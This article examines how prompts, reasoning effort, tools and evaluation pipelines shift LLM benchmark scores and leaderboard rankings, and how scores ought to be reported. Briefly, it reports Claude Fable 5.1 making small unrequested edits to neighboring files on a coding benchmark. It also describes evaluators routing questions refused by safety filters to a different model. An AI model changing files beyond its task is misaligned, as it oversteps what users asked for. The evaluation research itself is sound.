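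Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved much more consistently over Gemini 2.0 Flash on the reasoning tasks. Its largest reported gain was 24.7% on algorithmic puzzles, such as working out how many minutes it takes for rot to spread across a grid of kiwis. It is unclear whether this gain is in percentage points or relative terms. Each model answered 200 of these puzzles once, so the difference between two scores should be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points. Since 24.7 is not, either some replies were left out of the calculation or the figure is a relative increase. For example, a rise from 38.5% to 48.0% would be 9.5 percentage points, but 24.7% in relative terms.

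The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of training, because it used a model's recommended prompt where one existed. Vals AI ran a cleaner comparison on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro. It gave every model the same step-by-step prompt and tested nine of them with thinking mode both on and off.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 63.41% | 72.78% | +9.37 |
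| Grok 4.1 Fast | 63.70% | 72.66% | +8.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 68.00% | 71.92% | +3.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.72% | 77.51% | +3.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.52% | 75.10% | +3.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (September 2025) | 72.54% | 75.43% | +2.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.39% | 74.93% | +2.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.10% | 82.95% | +1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 79.48% | 80.75% | +1.27 |

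All nine models scored higher with thinking on. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest gains could individually be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce gains in all nine models. The prompt asked for written steps in both conditions, so the gains show what trained reasoning adds to prompted reasoning, which was 1 to 4 points for most of these models. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 75 seconds per question instead of 20 and answered a net 32 more of the 1,730 questions correctly.

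The models that scored highest without thinking mode gained the least from it. They may have had fewer errors left to correct, or their replies to a step-by-step prompt may already have contained reasoning similar to what thinking mode produces.

### Effort, tools and attempts in published scores

Developers now state the reasoning effort behind a score more often than the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says its standard set-up uses maximum effort and default sampling settings and averages five trials, with exceptions noted for individual benchmarks. According to CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*, a reseller's page, the model's default effort is "high", two levels below the maximum. At the default setting, the model therefore thinks less than it did for its published scores.

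Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes a similar policy. Its Gemini scores are pass@1, meaning that every attempt counts, not just the best of several. Google DeepMind averages several trials on small benchmarks. For rival models, it mostly uses the developers' own figures, at the maximum reasoning setting where available.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 both report Chartography instead of MMMU-Pro. Chartography has 100 tasks on specialized charts such as wind roses and survival curves. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code on it. That 43.6-point difference is far larger than any prompt effect in the studies of roles or step-by-step reasoning on image benchmarks.

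Tools also narrowed Fable 5.1's lead over the older Claude Opus 5 from 13.0 points to 3.2. In Google DeepMind's table, Gemini 4 Carbon is first at 72.5% and Fable 5.1 scores 46.2%, close to Anthropic's figure without tools. Comparing Gemini 4 Carbon's 72.5% with Anthropic's 86.2% for Fable 5.1 would reverse that ranking, probably only because one model had tools.

There is less evidence on how much effort alone changes accuracy on images. Anthropic plots Chartography scores at several effort levels but gives the numbers only for maximum effort. It found that letting the model manipulate the image can be "significantly more cost-effective than simply enabling adaptive thinking". On BenchCAD, where the model must write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures, Anthropic reports that scores rise substantially with more computation, especially when the model can check its work visually.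 More thinking in text helps less than looking at the picture again, which fits the earlier finding that the visual steps are the hard ones.

More effort can also lower a score. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher effort, its code kept improving, but it also made small unrequested changes, such as a comment in a neighboring file, which the benchmark counts as failures. An instruction to be brief reduced these changes, although Anthropic left it out of the reported runs. Prompts can therefore still change a current model's results, at least when they tell it something about the grading criteria.

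Independent testers do report MMMU-Pro. In Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort both score 89%, and Gemini 4 Argon at medium effort scores 88%. The labels show each model's effort setting, but the comparison is still not equal because one developer's "medium" may not involve the same amount of thinking as another's.

Settings can also vary within a single leaderboard. Vals AI's benchmark page describes a temperature of 0 and a limit of 16,384 output tokens for thinking models, but its page on the top-ranked model, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), lists the default temperature, maximum effort and a limit of 128,000 tokens. The limit matters because a model that runs out of tokens while still thinking never gives an answer. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77% on this benchmark, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen 3.5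 Flash scored 81.91%. Unfinished or unreadable replies are a much more likely cause of the Plus score than a lack of knowledge.

Such differences are easily mistaken for prompt effects. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.5% on MMMU-Pro in Google's model card and 88.2% in Vals AI's test, and it attributes the gap to Vals AI's chain-of-thought prompt. A better explanation is that Vals AI uses the easier four-option version of the benchmark, since Google ran the model at a high thinking level and it was already reasoning.

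Scores can also depend on how evaluators handle safety filters. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some test questions triggered the filters of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. Evaluators who used the API received refusals and could either count them as failures or send the questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Counting refusals as failures lowers the score for reasons other than ability, while sending the questions to Opus 4.8 mixes two models' answers in one score.

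### What developers now advise

Developers' advice on step-by-step instructions has changed more than their advice on roles. OpenAI advised users not to tell its reasoning models to "think step by step". When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that prompts written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It suggested that users consider removing old instructions if the model does better without them. Developers' guides still include roles, but Anthropic's current guide recommends them for behavior and tone rather than accuracy.

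Tests of roles on reasoning models broadly support the narrower claim. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) tested whether these models hold back knowledge their assigned character should not have. A simple role mostly failed to limit them, and their reasoning stayed coherent. When the prompt explicitly told them to respect the character's limits, some models held back more, but Gemma then sounded less like the character. OLMo-3-7B-Think behaved almost identically under every prompt.

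If a role cannot make a model worse at calculus, it is unlikely to make the model better, though one does not strictly imply the other. Roles do affect some reasoning models, since o4-mini was less accurate in the Wharton study when it played a layperson or a child.

### Little room left to measure a gain

High scores now make prompt effects hard to detect on MMMU-Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.64% in Vals AI's test, so it got about 162 of the 1,730 questions wrong. The step-by-step prompt added roughly 3 points for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond. To add as much here, a prompt would have to correct about a third of those errors, and some of them may come from faulty questions that no prompt can fix.

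Removing the same share of errors also adds fewer points when a model's score is already high. A prompt that corrects a tenth of a model's wrong answers without changing any right ones adds 5 points to a model that scores 50%, but only 0.9 points to Fable 5.1. If the prompt also randomly changes 40 other answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, Fable 5.1's net gain is still about 16 questions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.0 points. An evaluator would probably report no significant effect, even though the prompt had removed a tenth of the model's errors.

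Chartography leaves plenty of room for a prompt to help, because Fable 5.1 still gets more than half of the tasks wrong without tools. But it has only 100 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 43% is about 5 points, and repeating the same tasks removes only part of that. The multimodal part of MedXpertQA, with 2,000 questions, would be more useful if current models still miss a good share of them. GPT-5 missed more than a quarter in 2025.

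No published experiment appears to have tested an expert role or a step-by-step instruction on MMMU-Pro or MedXpertQA with GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.1. The closest evidence is Chen's persona tests, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but used simple photos and no expert roles. The small effects measured in o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash make a large effect in these newer models unlikely. Either prompt could still raise or lower a score by a point or two, which would be enough to change the order at the top of the MMMU-Pro rankings.

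## Do headline scores measure the model or the prompt?

Because even a small change of score can reorder a leaderboard, many evaluators argue that a headline score never describes a model alone. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's score changes when its prompt changes.
2. The change is larger for some models than for others.
3. Developers choose their own prompts and often do not disclose them fully.

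If the premises hold, a published score measures a model together with its evaluation pipeline, including the prompt, settings, tools, answer extraction and scoring. Rankings can also depend on the pipeline, but only if models respond differently to it or receive different prompts. This becomes a practical problem when prompts are poorly disclosed, because readers can't allow for their effects.

Some evaluators go further and claim that prompts matter as much as capability. That claim needs stronger evidence than the claim that prompts have some effect, because it compares the sizes of the two effects.

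### How much scores change

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people misread scores on engineering benchmarks. The researchers reproduced MMLU, ScienceQA, SceMQA and MatSciBench. Changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others. On MatSciBench, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 74% to 38% without access to tools.

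Both results support the view that scores depend on both the model and the pipeline, but only the smaller result is about prompts. The larger one is about whether the model can run code. Without code, the model loses a way to calculate that rewording the question would not restore.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, explained in its Gradient Updates newsletter why scores are hard to reproduce. Four evaluation programs present the same GPQA Diamond questions in four different ways. One is *simple-evals*, a small library that OpenAI released to be transparent about its published scores.

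| Program | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks like the one it used.

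Other parts of the pipeline had larger effects. An AI agent's scaffold is the software that supplies its prompts and tools. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Open-weight models also scored differently depending on which company hosted them. Some hosts returned errors or cut replies short, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this test. An intermediary service failed to pass the requested reasoning effort to one host, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

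The most extreme effects come from faulty set-ups. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark made models stop writing at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before answering, so its replies were empty. Correcting the fault raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

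Typical effects in the same study were much smaller. On one task, zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts produced scores up to 40 points apart, but the median spread across the ten models was 7 points. Different extraction rules changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. An evaluator who reads a few replies would probably notice the faults that caused the largest changes, but a 7-point shift is easier to miss because the resulting score looks plausible.

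### Unequal gains

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University measured how much different models gain from better prompts. They worked with Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a widely used benchmarking framework. They tested six models on seven text benchmarks, four of them medical, using five prompting methods. The baseline was a common HELM set-up, a zero-shot prompt without CoT. The table gives each model's average over the seven benchmarks.

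| Model | HELM baseline | Step by step | Best of the five methods | Best minus baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% | +2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | +7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | +12.6 |

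The average gain was about 6 points. Picking the best of five scores after seeing the results inflates the gain slightly through luck, but the step-by-step prompt alone accounts for 5.7 of those points. The only reasoning model, o3-mini, gained the least, presumably because it already reasoned under the baseline prompt. Qwen3 4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, gained the most.

These differences change how far apart the models appear. o3-mini leads Qwen3 4B by 23 points with the baseline prompt, but by only 13 when each model uses its best method.

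### What developers disclose

OpenAI's simple-evals includes a table of scores for OpenAI's models and ten models from other companies. OpenAI documented the prompts it used for its own models, but it took the other companies' scores from published reports and listed the prompt for all ten as "unknown".

Benchmark creators also document their settings incompletely. Berriche and colleagues checked each of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks for nine settings, including the prompt template, token limit and scoring rule. They could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone. Even a documented setting may be wrong. The paper for the CyberMetric benchmark specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released program effectively uses 0. For one model, this discrepancy changed the score by 40 points.

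Incomplete disclosure does not always make a score misleading. Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs, even though the prompts differed. Developers of current models also tend to state the reasoning effort used.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

A 2023 comparison shows how a ranking can depend on the prompting method even when a developer discloses the method. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, gave Gemini Ultra's MMLU score as 90.04%, above both the 89.8% estimated for human experts and the previous best result, GPT-4's 86.4%.

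GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five worked examples. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 step-by-step replies to each question and counted the most common answer if enough replies agreed. Otherwise, it counted the model's direct answer. Google chose the required level of agreement on separate validation questions, which avoids tuning it to the test.

With five worked examples each, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra 86.4% to 83.7%. GPT-4 also led when both models answered directly, and when each gave 32 step-by-step replies with no fallback to the direct answer. Gemini Ultra led only with the fallback, 90.04% to 87.29%. Google's report includes all these comparisons, but a reader who saw only the headline would not have known that most of the methods favored GPT-4.

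Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied the same month with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023). It raised GPT-4's score to 90.10% with Medprompt+, which combines selected worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, a vote over many replies and some simpler prompts. The lead over Gemini Ultra was 0.06 points, or about eight of MMLU's 14,000 questions, which is far too small to show that either model is better. Medprompt+ also relied on confidence scores that GPT-4's public interface did not yet provide, so ordinary customers could not have reproduced the result.

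OpenAI later listed Gemini Ultra at 83.7% in simple-evals, the same as Google's score with five worked examples. In the same table, it listed a score of 84.7%, from a plain step-by-step prompt, for the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested. Each model's published scores therefore span more than five points, and either model can rank higher depending on which scores are compared.

### Do prompts matter as much as capability?

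Aali and colleagues found that the six models' average scores fell in the same order under all five prompting methods, from o3-mini at the top to Qwen3 4B at the bottom. These averages mostly weigh against their statement that reported scores "can reflect prompt choice as much as model capability".

In a rough comparison, differences between models account for about 75% of the variance in the study's 30 averages, one for each combination of model and method. Differences between methods account for about 18%, so on this measure the choice of model mattered about four times as much as the choice of prompt. The remaining 7% comes from models responding differently to the same method.

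The share of variance due to the prompting method depends on which models the study includes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o score within 2 points of each other under every method. If the study had compared only those two, the prompting method would account for about 96% of the variance. Even then, a prompt that raises both scores equally could reverse their order only if one model received it and the other didn't.

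The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from Qwen3 4B. With a step-by-step prompt, it averages 59.0%, above the baseline score of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size. But when both models get the step-by-step prompt, Llama leads by 5 points.

Moving to a newer generation of models has also raised accuracy more than elaborate prompting has. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, found that o1-preview without special prompting largely outperformed GPT-4 models with Medprompt, the method behind Microsoft's record. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered o1-preview's performance. Part of o1-preview's advantage is that it was trained to do the kind of reasoning that GPT-4 models were prompted to do with Medprompt, so its scores without special prompting include some of the gain that used to be attributed to the prompt.

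Capability generally explains most of the difference between models whose scores are far apart, but the prompt can determine which of two models with close scores ranks higher. This matters for leaderboards because the top few places get the most attention, and the scores there are usually close.

### One plain prompt for every model

If the prompt can affect a ranking, evaluators need a fair way to choose it. The simplest way is to give every model the same plain prompt. OpenAI did this in simple-evals, using zero-shot CoT prompts with short instructions such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem". Its documentation describes role-playing prompts and worked examples as carryovers from testing older models, which were worse at following instructions. OpenAI argues that plain prompts better reflect realistic use.

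A plain prompt is easy to run and check, and hard to tune in one model's favor. HELM's creators used simple prompts partly to encourage developers to build models that don't need "model-specific incantations". The approach also works on a large scale. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the Open LLM Leaderboard tested 4,576 models with one public program and made every result permanent so that developers could not publish only their best results.

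The main objection to comparing models with a shared prompt is that the same words do not give every model the same opportunity to reason, as with GPT-5 and GPT-4o. A shared prompt also leaves other settings, such as reasoning effort, free to vary. In OpenAI's table, o3-mini scores 67.6% on GPQA at low effort, 74.9% at medium and 77.2% at high.

Even simple-evals varied its prompt by model. It gave GPT-4.1 the system message "You are a helpful assistant", gave OpenAI's o-series reasoning models none, and used a much longer message for some Claude models. These exceptions may be sensible, but each requires a judgment about what suits a particular model, and using a single plain prompt is supposed to avoid such judgments.

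### The best prompt for each model

An evaluator can instead search for the prompt that works best for each model. Aali and colleagues automated this search with DSPy. Three of their five methods need no search: the HELM baseline, the same instruction in DSPy's layout, and that layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The other two use training questions to search for a better prompt.

Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search (BFRS) runs the model on training questions. When the model answers one correctly, the question and reply become a candidate worked example. BFRS then builds 16 prompts, each with up to three randomly chosen examples, tests them on up to 100 validation questions, and keeps the one with the highest score.

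MIPROv2 collects examples in the same way and also has a language model write new instructions. It gives that model a summary of the dataset, some examples and the results of earlier trials. It then tests 13 combinations of instructions and examples, using the scores so far to decide which to try next. Neither method uses the test questions, and HELM scores the final answers in the usual way.

When each model used whichever of the five methods worked best for it, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Three pairs of models switched places.

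| Benchmark | Models | HELM baseline | Best method for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (varied subjects) | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 78.4%, 80.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 84.2%, 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 34.7%, 35.3% |

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Claude's final lead on MedCalc-Bench is only six questions out of 1,000. The more important change is the disappearance of o3-mini's 13-point lead. In the baseline, o3-mini could reason before answering, while Claude, an ordinary model, had no room to work through the calculation. A prompt that let both models reason would have been more useful to anyone choosing between them for that task.

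Searching for better prompts improved accuracy little beyond what step-by-step reasoning achieved. With step-by-step reasoning added to the DSPy layout, average accuracy across all models and benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 66.2%. The two search methods raised it only to 66.3%. The step-by-step prompt used 164 more tokens than the baseline, while the searched prompts used over 1,700 more.

A search can also pick a bad prompt. On MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 64.7% to 56.5%, although a plain step-by-step prompt had raised it to 68.5%. The researchers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, so the prompt that did best on them may have done so by chance. The best scores also don't show the most these models could do, because the study limited replies to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for a long calculation.

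The main objection to this approach is that developers can put more effort into prompts for their own models than for competitors'. Aali and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage such gaming and mention reporting the search budget as one safeguard. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, suggest a fairer version, comparing models with the same program and optimization strategy. Each model then gets its own prompt, which the evaluator still has to score on questions that weren't used to find it.

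### A distribution over many prompts

To avoid depending on a single prompt, an evaluator can test many and report how the scores vary. But running 100 prompt templates on MMLU's 14,000 questions would take 1.4 million replies per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that uses a small share of those replies to estimate how scores are distributed across the templates.

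The method treats the test as a grid, with a row for each template and a column for each question. The evaluator fills in a small part of the grid, spreading the tests so that every template and every question gets about the same number. A statistical model from educational testing then estimates how well each template works, θᵢ, and how hard each question is, βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer with template i on question j is

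P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

For example, if a template has a θ of 1 and a question has a β of 0.5, the probability of a correct answer is 62%. With a weaker template whose θ is 0.5, it falls to 50%. PromptEval uses the real result where one exists and the estimated probability otherwise. Suppose a template has real results for 20 of 200 questions, 14 of them correct, and the estimated probabilities for the other 180 average 65%. Its estimated score is (14 + 117) / 200, or 65.5%.

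Maia Polo and colleagues found that PromptEval can accurately estimate the distribution of MMLU scores across 100 prompt templates using about as much compute as two ordinary evaluations. They suggest treating the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get.

They also ran 15 open-weight models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, each model's scores varied relatively little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, most models' scores differed by around 10 points on average between their best and worst templates. No group of templates worked best across models, so a template that favors one model may disadvantage another.

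Much of the 10-point spread could be due to chance. An average MMLU subject has about 246 questions. If any two equally good templates gave different results on a random tenth of them, the best and worst of 100 templates would typically score about 7 points apart. The stable overall ranking is therefore firmer evidence than the variation within subjects.

Rankings changed more when the researchers instead varied the prompt that tells a grading model how to judge answers. They had GPT-4o mini grade four models of similar ability using 100 versions of this prompt. The order of the four models changed in 36% of the versions, although their answers stayed the same.

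The main objection to reporting a distribution is that it depends on which templates someone chooses. Many of the MMLU templates differed only in details such as colons and dashes, so their 95th percentile doesn't really show what an expert could achieve. A set that included CoT prompts would give a different distribution. It would also fit the statistical model less well, because the model assumes that a good template helps on every question, whereas CoT helps on some kinds of question and hurts on others. Estimating scores for the best and worst templates also takes more data than estimating the median.

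### The prompts that people write

Most people who use a model write neither benchmark prompts nor optimized ones. An evaluator who wants to measure everyday performance could collect real requests and test models on those. Such a test might include expert roles even if they don't improve accuracy, because some people begin their requests with one.

The leaderboard LMArena comes close to this approach. Its users write their own prompts and vote for the reply they prefer. But the people who visit a leaderboard may not resemble a hospital's staff or a company's customers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analyzed LMArena's data and found that the prompts lean heavily toward certain topics and that model rankings differ between types of prompt. A different mix of users could therefore change which model ranks first.

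Real requests also rarely come with an answer key. Votes measure which reply people like, and people may prefer a confident, detailed answer to a correct one. As a compromise, an evaluator could keep the benchmark's questions and answers but have a sample of intended users write the instructions. The results would apply to those users, and the evaluator would need to repeat the exercise for a different group.

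### Matching the prompt to the purpose

Each approach suits a different purpose. Suppose two models get these invented scores on the same benchmark:

| Prompt or summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 60% | 61% |
| 5th percentile of 100 prompts | 46% | 57% |
| Median of 100 prompts | 62% | 60% |
| Best prompt found, scored on new questions | 73% | 65% |

A company whose customers write their own prompts might prefer model B because it seldom does badly, while one with engineers who can refine a single prompt would probably choose model A. The median across the 100 prompts indicates typical performance if those prompts resemble the ones people will use, but a sample of real prompts is better.

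An evaluator comparing models should use the same prompt or search procedure for each and check whether the ranking holds under a second reasonable prompt. In this example, B scores 1 point higher with the plain prompt, but A's median score is 2 points higher, so the evaluator should report that the models are about equal in typical use.

Safety decisions often depend on the most a model can do. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70% on a test of dangerous knowledge. Model A can pass that threshold, but an evaluator who used only the plain prompt would not discover this. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and too little of it could leave a dangerous capability unnoticed.

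*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It recommends always scoring answers the same way, but says that how strictly to standardize prompts and settings depends on the evaluation's purpose. Evaluators who want an upper estimate may need to revise the prompt repeatedly, for example to reduce refusals, and should document every change and its effect. The network also warns that elicitation can overfit, so the table's last row uses new questions.

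An evaluator learns more from a successful prompt search than from a failed one. A prompt that reaches 73% on new questions shows that the model can perform at that level. If no prompt gets above 65%, someone with more time, better tools or a higher token limit might still do better. A search for an upper estimate should therefore include tools and reasoning effort as well as wording. For agents, Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, but leading products such as Claude Code to assess the limits of what AI can do.

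### What to publish with a score

Readers can interpret a score only if they know what produced it. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance on running and reporting automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) argues that each row of an AI agent leaderboard represents a full configuration, including the scaffold, tools, prompts and budget. The following details matter most for interpreting a score.

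| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | Three versions of GPT-4o score between 85.7% and 88.7% on MMLU in OpenAI's table. |
| Full prompt, including any system message and worked examples | In one cybersecurity benchmark, a placeholder in the prompt led four of ten models to give unusable replies. |
| Reasoning effort, temperature and token limit | GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% when a five-token limit made every request fail, and 81.4% with a limit of 16. |
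| Tools and number of attempts | On the agent benchmark tau2-bench, counting any success in four attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. |
| Extraction rule and treatment of unreadable replies | Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. It scored 100% when unreadable replies didn't count and 0.2% when they did. |
| Number of prompts tried, and the questions used to choose among them | A lucky result can look like a better prompt. |
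| Margin of error and scores under other reasonable prompts | Readers may treat a small or fragile lead as a real difference. |

If a language model grades the answers, readers need the same information about the grader. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends reporting its version, size, date of access, sampling settings and final prompt, as well as how its output becomes a score.

Berriche and colleagues also recommend saving the models' raw replies. Other researchers can then apply a different extraction or scoring rule without running the models again, which may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn a version. Publishing the replies in full could put test questions into future training data, so the maintainers of a benchmark with private questions may have to limit access to the replies.

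A developer that prefers its own prompt can also publish a score from a plain, public prompt. The difference between the two scores would show how much the model gained from the developer's chosen method, as Google's two scores for Gemini Ultra did.
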